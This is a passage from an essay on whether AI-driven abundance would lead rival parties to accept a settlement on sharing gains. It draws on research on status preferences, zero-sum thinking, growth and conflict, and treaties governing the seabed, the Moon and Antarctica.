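so that she would give up about *b*% of her own wealth to make others 1% poorer. The average for *b* in Bottan and colleagues' paid experiment was 0.164.

With this curve, she would choose $50,000 over $100,000 in Solnick and Hemenway's question if *b* is more than one-third. The threshold in Mageli's question is almost the same. But if AI would make her a thousand times richer and everyone else two thousand times richer, she would prefer to keep things as they are only if *b* is above 0.91. People with a *b* of 0.4 and people with a *b* of 1 would give the same survey answers, so the surveys don't show how many people would refuse such a change.

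The same curve can be added to Drexler's model of a thousandfold expansion. The table shows A's break-even chance of success when it tries to take 90% instead of accepting half. In the first column of results, a failed attempt puts both back where they started. In the second, a failed attempt leaves A with 10% and B with 90%.

| *b* | Failure wipes out the growth | Failure leaves A with 10% |
|---|---|---|
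| 0 | 92% | 73% |
| 0.164 | 87% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 58% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% |

If A cares about rank as much as the surveys find on average, its break-even chance falls by only five or six points. At a *b* of 1, though, the argument fails, because A cares only about how its wealth compares with B's. If a failed grab destroys the growth, the two are equal again, as they would have been under the settlement, so A has nothing to lose and will attempt a grab however small its chance of success.

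The average person seems to be far from that, but a leader who has spent thirty years competing for high office may not be.

### Whether growth makes countries happier

If *b* were 1 for everybody, growth that made everyone richer at the same rate would make nobody better off. Easterlin's best-known finding seemed to suggest that this happens. At any given time, richer people report being happier than poorer people, but he found that countries don't become happier in the long run as they get richer. In *People Barely Care About Relative Income*, Caplan (2025) says the standard explanation is that people mainly want to be richer than others, but he disputes this explanation.

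In 2008, the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged Easterlin's finding. Using data from many more countries, they argued that people in richer countries are happier and that happiness tends to rise with economic growth. Easterlin and his colleagues replied that the link between growth and happiness disappears over periods of ten years or more. In 2023, Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers reported that happiness keeps rising with income for most Americans, even at high incomes. Their result doesn't settle whether happiness depends on income itself or on relative position, because people who earn more than others also rank higher.

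Even if Easterlin is right, *b* need not be close to 1, since people might just get used to being richer. Davis and Wu (2020) say there is overwhelming evidence that people care about status, but people can care about status a good deal and still care more about having enough. Besides, whether people sign an agreement depends on what they expect to gain from it, so a government might sign to gain wealth that leaves its citizens no happier twenty years later.

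### Three replies

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler argues that growth softens the problem of status because large gaps in wealth become compatible with high living standards for everyone. This is a good answer to objections about poverty, but it doesn't address objections to ranking last. Donald Hirsch notes that between 1968 and 1995, the richest fifth of British families more than doubled their spending on toys, while the poorest fifth spent hardly any more. In Drexler's future, the poorest children would have plenty of toys, but their toys could still be worse than other children's.

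In *Stratified Utopia*, Nardo compares collecting distant galaxies for status to showing off the total weight of one's possessions, when people are impressed by their price. If that is right, rich people will have less reason to race for distant galaxies, but they will compete harder for property near Earth, which people with ordinary wants need. The woman in the inheritance example may find that her house costs far more than she expected because collectors are bidding against one another for the whole street.

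Nardo also points out that a race for status wastes resources. If two rivals each buy another thousand galaxies, both have spent resources and neither has moved ahead. Both would do better to agree on a limit. Nardo expects negotiation to produce one, though uncoordinated markets or war might not.

A limit tends to preserve the existing order. Whoever is ahead will be glad to sign, but a rival who hopes to overtake them will see the limit as a way to keep them in second place. Both also have a reason to cheat, so someone has to check how many galaxies each one holds.

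In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, the economist Robert Frank argues that competition for relative position does large, tangible harm to people who can't easily avoid it. His remedy, modelled on pollution charges, would still let people change their rank. Under a charge on very large houses, for instance, a newcomer could build the largest house in town if he was willing to pay for it. If everyone built somewhat smaller houses as a result, the order would stay much the same and they would all have more left to spend on other things.

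Another reply is that people can seek status in many different areas. One person can be the best cook in the district, another the best chess player and a third the most respected member of her church. With ten areas to compete in, ten people could each be first in one. Abundance would give people more time to improve their standing in existing areas and to create new ones.

Having many status rankings can satisfy more people only if they care about different rankings and others pay attention to them. Bottan and colleagues estimate that being seen matters much more than private satisfaction. If so, the world's best player of a game nobody follows will get little from her position. People may also value some rankings more than others. As long as almost everyone looks up to the rich, a chess champion may feel that his title is second best.

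Keynes predicted that around 2030, when everyone had enough, some people would still pursue wealth blindly, but the rest would no longer feel obliged to applaud them. There is little sign of this so far.

### Which wants a thin framework can allow

A thin framework doesn't need to stop people from wanting to be first. It can allow competition for prizes, reputations, original paintings and the best view of the harbour, as long as the losers lose only their place. The rules of property and contract already cover most of this competition. Many people may also have fairly modest ambitions. According to the University of Vermont, a later survey by Solnick suggested that Americans want to be "just ahead" of their neighbours.

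Some competition harms people who never chose to take part. If parents must work longer hours because everyone else has hired a tutor, or if one person's tower shades a whole street, the framework needs a charge or a limit. Each such rule makes the framework a little less thin, and someone has to decide which kinds of competition are harmful enough to justify one.

Wanting to dominate others is different from wanting the finest garden in town, which requires the neighbours to have worse gardens. A man who wants his neighbours to obey him needs them to stop running their own lives, and the framework exists to prevent that. Drexler's exception for power over others is therefore important.

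Abundance may even make the desire for other people's submission harder to satisfy peacefully. A rich man in a poor country can hire servants who will flatter him and put up with his temper because they need the wages. Once everyone is rich, few people will do that for any sum he can offer. Machines could do the housework, but they couldn't give him the submission of other people, so he would have to give up that desire or use force.

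A government may want to be stronger than its rivals only because it fears them, in which case good defences could make it safe without superiority. But it may also want to be first as an end in itself, and its citizens may encourage it. Solnick and Hemenway (2005) found that people chose to be ahead more often for public goods than for private ones, although Mageli cites other research in which people cared less about relative position for public goods.

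A framework can let such a government compete in ways that leave its rivals free, for example by pursuing scientific prizes or building the first city on Mars. If the government will accept only the power to command other states, no share of the new wealth will satisfy it, and the other parties will need enough combined strength to refuse its demand.

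## What population data show about growth and conflict

Some people would turn down a settlement because they want to stay ahead of others, and some because they don't believe that everyone can gain at once. The anthropologist George Foster called this second attitude the "image of limited good" in the 1960s, after working in rural Mexico. Where land is fixed and there is little trade, one family's gain is usually another's loss, and people may come to assume that all wealth works this way.

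A party that sees the world as zero-sum won't trust an offer of shared gains, however large. But if living through growth makes people's thinking less zero-sum, AI-driven abundance might itself help make them willing to accept such offers.

### Growing up with growth

*Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of about 20,400 US residents, conducted between October 2020 and July 2023. Respondents said how far they agreed that when one side gets richer, it is at the other's expense, for four pairs: ethnic groups, citizens and non-citizens, trading partners, and income classes. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, even though some appeal more to the left and others to the right. The researchers therefore combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.51 and a standard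 deviation of 0.21.

Respondents with higher scores were more likely to favour restricting immigration, but also more likely to favour redistribution from rich to poor. So they might be suspicious of a settlement that promised growth for all, but more open to one that specified who would get what.

Respondents also rated the incomes of their own household and those of their parents, grandparents and great-grandparents on a five-step scale from far below average to far above it. For each step a family had climbed since the great-grandparents' time, the respondent's index was about 0.022 lower, or a tenth of a standard deviation. The pattern also held when Chinoy and colleagues measured mobility from occupations, which suggests it doesn't arise only because people with a gloomy view of the world remember their family history as gloomier than it was.

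This result is weaker evidence about abundance than it seems, because the scale measures a family's standing relative to others, which doesn't change when everyone gets richer at the same rate. Still, moving up was linked to less zero-sum thinking, while moving down had no clear link to more of it. A society in which families often change places might therefore have less zero-sum thinking overall, and a settlement that kept families in their current ranks would lose that benefit.

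To study the effect of growth itself, Chinoy and colleagues used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries to place themselves between the view that people can get rich only at the expense of others and the view that wealth can grow until there is enough for everyone. In the United States, older people grew up with faster growth and are less zero-sum, but age could also explain this. Other countries had booms and slumps at different times, so the researchers could separate the effect of growth from the effect of age.

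Among 91,029 people, those who had experienced faster economic growth in their first 20 years were less inclined to zero-sum thinking, the belief that wealth comes at someone else's expense. The effect is small. Someone who grew up with 5% annual growth in income per head, rather than none, would score about 0.02 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. A thousandfold expansion over 20 years would require growth of about 41% a year. If the same linear relationship held at that rate, the average score would fall by about 0.15, from the middle of the scale to roughly a third of the way along it. That estimate is not very reliable, because nearly all the data lie between −5% and 5%. Even if it were right, many people would still think that wealth comes at someone else's expense.

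The World Values Survey question is also a rough measure. When Chinoy and colleagues asked it of some of their American respondents, the answers had a correlation of only 0.18 with the four-question index. The comparison removes differences between countries and between birth years, but a country's schools or government may have improved in the same decades as its economy.

Timing is a bigger problem for Drexler's argument, because his parties have to see the prospect of shared gains before the expansion arrives, whereas this finding is about growth that people lived through as children. A minister who is 55 in 2030 grew up between 1975 and 1995, so AI-driven growth in 2029 would come too late to shape that upbringing. Chinoy and colleagues leave open whether shorter experiences later in life also shift people's thinking.

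Past conditions can shape how people think generations later. Americans who grew up in counties that relied more on slavery in 1860 tend to think in more zero-sum terms today, even though the American economy has grown enormously in the 160 years since. Growing up in a county where enslaved people made up half the population, rather than one with no slavery, is associated with a zero-sum index about 0.02 higher. People who learned to think in terms of scarcity might likewise misjudge an abundant world for a long time and pass the habit on to their children.

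### Rising incomes and tolerance

The economist Benjamin Friedman made the broader case in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005). He argued that people judge their living standards against what they were used to in the past and what others around them have. When most people are doing better than they or their parents did, they care less about doing better than their neighbours and can be more generous towards immigrants, minorities and the poor. Doing better than the neighbours matters more when incomes stagnate, because people no longer see an improvement on their own past.

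His evidence is mostly historical. For example, he links hostility to immigrants and the spread of racial segregation in the United States to the hard times of the late nineteenth century, and the civil rights laws to the long boom after the Second World War.

If Friedman is right, growth weakens the objection about rank, because people who see their own lives improving care less about their relative position. Solnick and Hemenway's respondents chose to be ahead more often when the sums were larger, which suggests the opposite. But they were comparing fixed incomes, and Friedman's claim is about incomes that keep rising.

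The Great Depression is the best-known problem for this history, as Friedman acknowledges. Americans responded to the worst slump they had ever had with the New Deal, which extended help to the old and the unemployed, while in Germany the same slump helped bring Hitler to power. The evidence also covers only a few dozen episodes in a handful of countries, so it is hard to rule out that something else, such as better schools, produced both the growth and the tolerance.

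Friedman's mechanism depends on how fast incomes are rising, not on how high they are, because people get used to a new standard of living. It therefore works best if growth never stops, unlike Drexler's argument, which works best with a single leap. If a thousandfold expansion came all at once and then stopped, Friedman's theory implies that the goodwill would fade once a generation had grown up knowing nothing else.

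The political scientist Ronald Inglehart gave more weight to the level of security. In *The Silent Revolution* (1977), he argued that people most want what is scarce and that their basic values form before they are adults. Europeans and Americans who grew up in the prosperous decades after 1945 took food and safety for granted, so they cared more about freedom and having a say. To measure this, he asked people to choose between four national goals: keeping order, fighting rising prices, protecting free speech and giving people more say in government. He later used the World Values Survey, which he founded, to trace a wider shift from "survival" values to "self-expression" values, including greater tolerance of homosexuality.

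The political scientist Harold Clarke and his colleagues argued that Inglehart's measure partly reflected current economic conditions, because people choose "fighting rising prices" when prices are rising and drop it when they are more worried about unemployment. Raymond Duch and Michaell Taylor, among others, thought education explained much of what Inglehart attributed to a secure childhood. Inglehart replied that the gap between generations had lasted through decades of changing inflation, which is a reasonable answer to Clarke's objection but doesn't address the one about education.

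Even if Inglehart was right that security caused the shift in values, the shift changed what people fought about and did not bring agreement. In *Cultural Backlash* (2019), Pippa Norris and Inglehart argued that the spread of liberal values had provoked older and more conservative voters into supporting authoritarian populists.

### When values become a luxury

Economists call something a luxury good if people spend a growing share of their income on it as they get richer. Enke, Polborn and Wu (2025), in *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Behavior*, apply the idea to voting. In their theory, voters care about both their own finances and their values, and richer voters give relatively more weight to their values. Vanderbilt University's summary of the paper lists examples of these values, including views on abortion, gun rights, environmentalism and gay marriage.

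For example, suppose two voters feel equally strongly about abortion, and the party that shares their view would cost each of them $2,000 a year. Suppose also that both have logarithmic utility, and that getting the abortion law they want would add 0.05 to each voter's utility. Losing $2,000 lowers utility by 0.105 for the voter who earns $20,000, but by only 0.010 for the voter who earns $200,000. The poorer voter therefore votes for the other party, while the richer one votes for the party that shares her view on abortion.

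But richer voters usually have more at stake in tax policy. If the party would cost a rich voter and a poor voter each a tenth of their income, both lose 0.105 units of logarithmic utility, so the rich voter has no more reason than the poor one to vote for her values. She has more reason only if the value of extra income falls faster than it does under logarithmic utility, which means a relative risk aversion above 1. As in the example of Lewd and his book, people who value extra money less are less greedy, but they are also harder to buy off.

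Enke and colleagues tested the theory on two datasets from the United States. A common story holds that poor people with conservative moral views vote against their economic interests when they choose the Republicans. The data showed that rich people with liberal moral views were considerably more likely to vote against theirs. An earlier version, *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Polarization*, draws out what this implies for parties over time:

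1. As incomes grow, more voters choose a party for its values.
2. Rich moral liberals move to the Democrats, and poor moral conservatives move to the Republicans, even though the latter have fallen further behind in relative income.
3. Each party's supporters become more alike on moral questions and less like the other party's.
4. If parties base their policies on what their supporters want, the two parties move further apart on those questions.

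On this account, growth sharpens conflict over values by making people less willing to set aside their opinions on issues like abortion for money, even though the opinions themselves stay the same. That shift is worrying if, as Jung and Clifford argue in *Varieties of Values*, moral values are uniquely divisive.

The evidence for the theory comes mainly from comparing rich and poor voters, who differ in much besides income, so it doesn't show directly what happens when a whole country gets richer. Voting also hardly tests what people would give up for their values. One vote hardly ever decides an election, so a rich liberal who votes for higher taxes almost never pays more because of it. Giving money away is a stricter test, and billionaires give a barely larger fraction of their wealth than the middle class does. Signing a settlement would be more like giving money away if it meant forgoing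 a large gain, and more like voting if the signer would get the gain anyway.

An election also forces people with different values into a contest that only one side can win. A pluralist settlement could instead let environmentalists and their opponents each run their own land as they liked. It would do less for someone who wants abortion to be legal everywhere or illegal everywhere.

This is compatible with Chinoy and colleagues' findings. People who grow up during economic growth may well learn that wealth can be shared and also have more time and money for disputes that wealth can't settle.

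### Coffee and oil

Economists have also studied what happens to armed violence when a poor region suddenly gets richer. In theory, a windfall has two opposing effects. If it raises wages, fewer people will join armed groups because they would give up more income by leaving their jobs, which is called the opportunity-cost effect. If it creates wealth that somebody could seize, it also raises the reward for fighting, which is called the rapacity effect.

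Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity price shocks and civil conflict*, found both effects in Colombia, whose two largest exports were coffee and oil. Growing coffee takes many workers, and when its price fell sharply in the 1990s, wages fell and violence rose more in the municipalities that grew more coffee. Oil production uses expensive equipment and employs few people. When the oil price rose, local governments in the oil region collected more revenue, and violence rose there too. The same pattern held in six other agricultural and natural-resource sectors.

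Comparing rich and poor municipalities makes it hard to tell whether poverty leads to violence, because war also makes places poor. World coffee prices help because they mostly reflect events outside Colombia. The researchers could compare how violence changed in coffee-growing municipalities and in others as the price moved. Colombia grows enough coffee to affect the world price a little, but violence that disrupted the harvest would have raised the price, and this violence came when the price was falling.

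Other researchers had reached different answers. Bazzi and Blattman (2014), for instance, found that even large price shocks had no effect on the outbreak of new conflicts. For *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2021) screened more than 350 quantitative studies and kept the 46 that used price changes as a natural experiment. The estimates in the table come from their 2020 draft, which put 88 results on a common scale. Each figure shows how many standard deviations conflict rises or falls when the price rises by one standard deviation.

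| Commodity | Number of results | Average for these studies | Average if the true effect varies between studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agricultural goods | 45 | −0.021 | −0.009 |
| Oil and gas | 13 | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| Artisanal minerals | 16 | +0.004 | +0.004 |
| Commercial minerals | 4 | 0.000 | +0.003 |
| All types together | 88 | −0.001 | +0.004 |

Overall, price rises made no difference to conflict, because higher crop prices reduced it while higher oil prices increased it. This is mildly good news for the abundance argument, because it means that conflict doesn't always increase when there is more wealth to fight over.

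The figures look tiny, partly because conflict has many causes. Blair and colleagues calculate that the average effect for crops implies 55% fewer attacks in the coffee-growing areas of Peru and Colombia from the near-tripling of coffee prices between 1993 and 1998. The result for crops is less certain when the analysis allows the true effect to vary between studies, because chance alone could then explain it. Some of the exceptions fit the theory. For example, higher banana prices made conflict worse only where large plantations grew the fruit, not where smaller farms used more labour.

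Higher prices for artisanal minerals, such as diamonds that people dig from riverbeds by hand, slightly increased conflict, probably because armed people can easily steal them. This mining employs many people, so the opportunity-cost effect should have reduced conflict. Prices for commercially mined minerals had no clear effect, and commercial mines are much harder to loot.

The worst conflicts, full civil wars, long seemed to be an exception. The one study in the collection that looked at how crop prices affect their onset, by Bazzi and Blattman, found little effect. Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, reanalysed their data on 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007 and traced the result to how they had measured prices. Their index weighted each crop by its share of the country's recent exports. A country's mix of crop exports may change as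 war approaches, so the index could change even if world prices hadn't. When Ciccone kept the weights fixed, a rise of one standard deviation in agricultural prices reduced the risk of a civil war starting by about 30%.

### Is AI more like coffee or oil?

If AI and robots do most of the work, the wealth they produce will come from data centres, power stations and automated factories, which employ few people, as oil production does. There would be much more to seize, but not the better-paid jobs that kept Colombian coffee pickers out of armed groups.

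Governments could replace those wages by paying everyone a share of the proceeds. This would give people a reason not to join a militia if joining meant losing the payment. Even an unconditional payment might discourage fighting a little, since people with comfortable lives have more to lose by dying. But if machines also do the fighting, leaders won't need recruits, and what ordinary people would lose by fighting will no longer restrain anyone.

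The effect of wealth on conflict also depends on how easily the wealth can be stolen. Ciccone cites a study by Andersen and colleagues (2022) of 132 countries between 1962 and 2009, which found that higher oil prices escalated conflict in countries with much of their oil on land but reduced it in countries with much of it offshore. Rebels can attack a pipeline far more easily than a platform at sea. A government can also use safe revenue to deter its opponents or buy them off.

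By this standard, some AI wealth is easy to loot and some is not. A militia that captured a data centre would struggle to run it, as it would with a commercial mine, but a thief could copy the trained model inside and carry it away, much like the diamonds. The finding about offshore oil supports the view that abundance is safer when it is easy to defend. However, the studies cover fighting within countries, not wars between them, and a rival state could run a data centre it captured.

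### From a few per cent to a thousandfold

The studies of commodity prices are the best evidence here about cause. They show how a change in price affects violence in the places that produce the commodity, usually within a year or so. The countries they cover are, on average, much poorer than the world as a whole. They don't measure slower processes, such as a government living on oil money for decades and no longer needing its citizens' taxes.

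These studies also can't show whether a country becomes more peaceful when all its districts do better together, which is the effect that matters most for the abundance argument. To isolate the effect of local prices, researchers subtract any change that all districts shared in the same year. If worldwide growth made every district more peaceful, the subtraction would remove that effect. The studies can still show that a coffee district becomes more peaceful when it does better than its neighbours.

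It is also unsafe to extrapolate these figures to a thousandfold rise, which is equivalent to about six and a half successive rises like the one in coffee prices. If each rise cut attacks by 55%, fewer than one in a hundred would remain. If instead each extra dollar on the price prevented the same number of attacks, there would be none left before the price had risen fivefold. For oil, the same exercise would predict ever more violence. The data can't show which curve is right, because no price in them rose nearly that far. People would also have changed their jobs, desires and weapons long before such a boom ended.

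The long record of economic growth is closer in scale to AI-driven abundance, but much harder to interpret. The European powers were richer in 1914 than they had ever been, and went to war anyway. The richest states have not fought one another since 1945, while their incomes multiplied. But nuclear weapons also date from 1945, so either they or rising incomes could have kept the peace.

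## What treaties over unclaimed resources show

Since 1945, rival governments have written rules for the deep seabed, outer space and Antarctica, which none of them fully controlled. They made most of these rules before anyone could mine there profitably. Drexler hopes governments will make rules for the gains from AI in much the same way.

### Manganese for 400,000 years

In 1967, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, told the General Assembly that lumps of metal on the Pacific floor held enough manganese for 400,000 years at the current rate of use, compared with about a century for known deposits on land. Pardo worried that the countries with the best technology would divide the seabed among themselves, and he proposed treating it as the "common heritage of mankind". In 1970 the Assembly adopted the principle by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions.

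Governments did not turn the principle into rules until 1982, when they finished the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Under the convention, no state can own any of the seabed beyond national limits, and mining there should benefit all of humanity. A new body, the International Seabed Authority, would license the miners. A company that wanted one site had to survey two of equal value and leave the second for developing countries or for the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining firm. The company might also have to sell the Enterprise its technology.

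Countries that already mined these metals on land didn't welcome a large new supply. Canada sold nickel, and Zaire and Zambia depended on copper and cobalt. These countries had votes, and the convention limited seabed production to protect them. This is a problem for the abundance argument, because a sudden increase in the supply of nickel helps buyers at the expense of sellers.

In April 1982, 130 countries voted for the convention, 4 voted against and 17 abstained. Israel voted no because the convention could have benefited national liberation movements such as the Palestine Liberation Organization, and Turkey and Venezuela voted no because of disputes with their neighbours over sea borders. Only the United States voted no because of the mining rules. President Reagan's government objected to the production limits, the forced sale of technology and the lack of a guaranteed American seat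 on the Authority's council. It also objected that other members could change the rules without American consent. Britain and West Germany, which had mining companies of their own, abstained and didn't sign.

Then metal prices fell in the 1980s, seabed mining stopped looking profitable, and companies that had spent heavily on exploring the Pacific shelved their plans. In 1994 governments rewrote the mining rules, and the rich countries got most of what they had asked for. The new agreement dropped the production limits and the compulsory sale of technology. It also guaranteed the United States a council seat if it joined, and let small groups of states with shared interests block decisions. Germany joined that year, Japan in 1996 and Britain in 1997. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the full Senate has never voted on it.

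Developing countries formally gave up a lot, but by then a share in seabed mining was worth very little, and they wanted the rich countries to join the convention.

### When somebody wanted to start digging

Interest in the lumps of metal has returned because they also contain nickel, cobalt and copper, which are used in batteries and weapons. Alberts and Alegría report in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that the Authority has approved 32 contracts to explore the seabed since 2001. Seventeen of them cover 1.23 million square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. Nobody has yet mined the seabed on a commercial scale.

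The Authority's members have been drafting rules for mining itself since 2014. According to A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026), the council's March 2026 meeting left open how to share the benefits, who would be liable for damage and how to compensate for environmental harm. The members met again in July, and RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) predicts that the talks will run into 2027. Governments agreed in 1982 that everyone should benefit from seabed mining, but they still haven't agreed on how to share the benefits.

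The United States lets American companies mine the international seabed under its own law. Congress passed the law in 1980 as an interim measure while governments negotiated the convention. The United States never joined the convention, so the law is still in force. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up seabed mining permits. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) describes what followed. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the scheme, began to let companies apply for exploration and mining rights together. The next day a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to mine 65,000 square kilometres, up from 25,000 in its earlier plans.

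Other companies followed. Alberts and Alegría find that in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, companies now hold or have applied for areas under American law that total about half the area the Authority has contracted out. Most of these applications came within a year and a half, whereas the Authority took 25 years to grant its contracts. Some of the applications cover seabed that the Authority has already contracted to others or reserved to benefit developing countries.

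The Metals Company's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga hold exploration contracts from the Authority, and the company's American application overlaps with them. The Authority opened an inquiry into whether the subsidiaries had broken their contracts. In June 2026 the Nauru subsidiary then took the Authority to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop it from cancelling the subsidiary's contract, as Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator* reports. On 18 July the tribunal's seabed chamber issued interim orders. They don't settle the dispute, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026), but they give the first judicial guidance on how the Authority should use its discretion in the meantime. At its July meeting the Authority extended the disputed contract.

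A company that can get an American permit has much less to lose if the Authority carries out its main threat, which is to cancel the company's contract. Yet The Metals Company went to court to keep its contract, so it evidently still values the shared rules. It may want protection in case a future American government reverses policy, or against lawsuits in countries that regard American permits as illegal.

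The United States is the only country known to accept applications to mine international waters on its own authority. The European Commission and some Chinese authorities dispute its legal basis for doing so, and 46 countries have called for a slowdown or halt to the industry. The convention has 172 parties, but one powerful country outside it has been enough to put the arrangement in doubt. In November, The Metals Company said it expected NOAA to decide on its application by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

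### Nobody owns the Moon

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty in January 1967, two and a half years before anyone walked on the Moon. The treaty forbids "national appropriation" of the Moon and other celestial bodies, whether by claiming sovereignty, occupying them or any other means. Each superpower gave up a chance to own the Moon and in return no longer had to fear that the other would. More than 110 states have joined, including every major space power.

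The Outer Space Treaty guarantees all states the freedom to use space, but it doesn't mention mining. So it is unclear whether a company that digs up lunar ice owns it, or whether selling it amounts to appropriating part of the Moon, which the treaty forbids.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 was meant to settle this with an idea from the seabed talks. It declared the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and committed its members to setting up an international system for sharing the benefits once mining was "about to become feasible". American campaigners for space settlement lobbied against it because they thought it would give an international body power over private ventures. The United States never signed, and neither did the Soviet Union or China. After Saudi Arabia's withdrawal took effect in January 2024, the agreement had 17 parties, none of which has ever launched a person into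 space on its own.

Governments then began passing their own laws on who owns resources extracted in space. A 2015 American law gives citizens ownership of whatever they extract from an asteroid or the Moon, but states that the United States does not claim the asteroid or the Moon itself. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021.

The Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles that the United States and seven other countries launched in 2020, take the same view. Signatories affirm that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. According to NASA, they also commit to sharing scientific data, helping people in distress and not interfering with each other's activities. They don't promise to share the proceeds of mining. Albania, Croatia, Côte d'Ivoire and San Marino joined in September 2026 (Dooren, *NASA Celebrates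 as Artemis Accords Surpasses 75 Signatories*, 2026), and Vietnam became the 78th signatory on 28 October (VietnamPlus, *US welcomes Vietnam's accession to Artemis Accords on space exploration*, 2026).

So 78 countries have accepted rules that don't require sharing, and 17 have accepted rules that do. The 78 countries' acceptance is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. San Marino, for example, gives up nothing by accepting that others may mine the Moon, and it gains a friendlier relationship with NASA. China and Russia, which might compete for lunar ice, have stayed out and are planning their own Moon base.

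Countries could end up competing on the Moon even though it is huge, because the most promising ice lies in permanently dark craters near the poles, and only a few ridges nearby get sunlight for most of the year. The Artemis Accords let signatories announce "safety zones" around their operations, in which others should avoid causing harmful interference. A country whose safety zone covers the best ridge has something close to ownership of it without claiming it.

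So far there has been little to fight over. In 2020 NASA agreed to buy small amounts of lunar soil from private companies, and one of them asked for a dollar. NASA's main aim was to set a precedent for selling resources from space.

### Seven claims in a freezer

By the 1950s, seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica. The claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped, and in 1952 Argentine sailors fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims but reserved the right to make their own.

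The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 set the dispute over territory aside without resolving it. The seven countries with claims didn't have to give them up, and the others didn't have to recognise them. While the treaty lasts, nobody can make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing anyone does there counts for or against a claim. All 12 countries then active in Antarctica signed. They also banned military bases and let each other inspect their stations. A government that had promised its voters never to give up its territory could sign without breaking that promise. Negotiators might leave the boundaries of Jerusalem vague for the same reason.

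The Antarctic Treaty doesn't mention minerals. In 1973, the year of the first oil crisis, a research ship found traces of natural gas under the Ross Sea, and governments began to take Antarctic oil seriously. They wanted to agree on rules before anyone made a valuable find, since a find would show who stood to gain.

Six years of negotiations produced a convention on Antarctic minerals in 1988. It allowed mining only in areas that the parties had opened by consensus, and only after they had judged the environmental risks. From 1983, Malaysia led a campaign at the United Nations by countries outside the negotiations, which objected to a small group deciding the future of a whole continent. Malaysia wanted Antarctica treated as the common heritage of mankind.

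The convention failed because members of the club turned against it. An Argentine supply ship sank off the Antarctic Peninsula in January 1989 and leaked fuel, and two months later the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska. Australia and France announced they wouldn't ratify the convention and called for a ban on mining instead. The convention couldn't take effect without the countries that had claims, and in the end nobody ratified it.

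In 1991 the Antarctic Treaty's members banned all mineral activity other than scientific research. The United States refused to sign until negotiators added a way to leave the ban. From 2048 any of the leading members can call a conference to review it. If the conference votes to lift the ban but too few countries ratify the change within three years, a country can withdraw. The ban has held so far, but there has been little pressure to break it, because ice covers about 98% of the continent and mining companies have much cheaper places to dig.

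### Plenty, ignorance or low value

Governments may have agreed because there was plenty for everyone, because they didn't know who would gain, or because the resources weren't worth much yet. The agreements differ enough to give some idea of which reason mattered most.

| Agreement | What states promised | Who seemed likely to gain from the resource | How the likely winners responded |
|---|---|---|---|
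| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | No new claims | Nobody knew | All joined |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | No claims | Either superpower | Both joined |
| Moon Agreement, 1979 | No claims, shared benefits | Countries with space programmes | The leading ones stayed out |
| Law of the Sea, 1982 | No claims, shared benefits | A few rich countries | Several refused |
| Seabed agreement, 1994 | The same, on easier terms | A few rich countries | Most joined, but not the United States |
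| Antarctic mining ban, 1991 | No mining | Nobody knew | All joined |

Abundance explains the least. The seabed held as much manganese in 1982, when the United States refused the terms, as it did in 1994, when most rich countries accepted them, and in 2025, when an American company applied to bypass the International Seabed Authority. Canada also saw cheap competition in the minerals that Pardo thought would provide plenty for everybody.

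Uncertainty about who would gain explains these treaties better than the remoteness or low value of the resources, because the countries that could guess they would win were the ones that refused to share. Lunar mining was no closer in 1979 than when the Outer Space Treaty was signed in 1967, and the Moon was worth no more. But the 1979 Moon Agreement called for the few countries with rockets to share with everyone else, and they could see who would be giving to whom.

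Low value matters too, since a country loses little today by giving up a distant gain, though it may regret the promise as the gain gets closer. Suppose a mine would earn a country $10 billion in profit 50 years from now. At an interest rate of 5%, promising to forgo that profit costs the country about $870 million in today's money. Forty-five years later, when the profit is only five years away, keeping the promise costs $7.8 billion, nine times as much, even if nobody has learned anything new about the mine.

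By contrast, governments claimed resources that were already valuable. In 1945 President Truman claimed the oil and minerals of the continental shelf off the American coast, and other governments soon made claims of their own. The 1982 convention then gave coastal states the resources within 200 nautical miles of their shores, including most of the fish people caught and most of the known offshore oil. The common heritage of mankind covered only what remained further out.

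Low value and plenty are partly the same explanation, though, because plenty elsewhere can make a disputed resource less valuable. This supports the abundance argument. Seabed metal became nearly worthless in the 1980s because there was enough cheap metal on land, and governments could accept a ban on Antarctic mining because they had minerals elsewhere. If AI made nickel much cheaper to recycle, the rush for the Pacific seabed might fade. But abundance eases a dispute only as long as the growth behind it doesn't depend on the disputed resource. A country that needs sunlight from space to run its AI systems will still want it when other goods are cheap.

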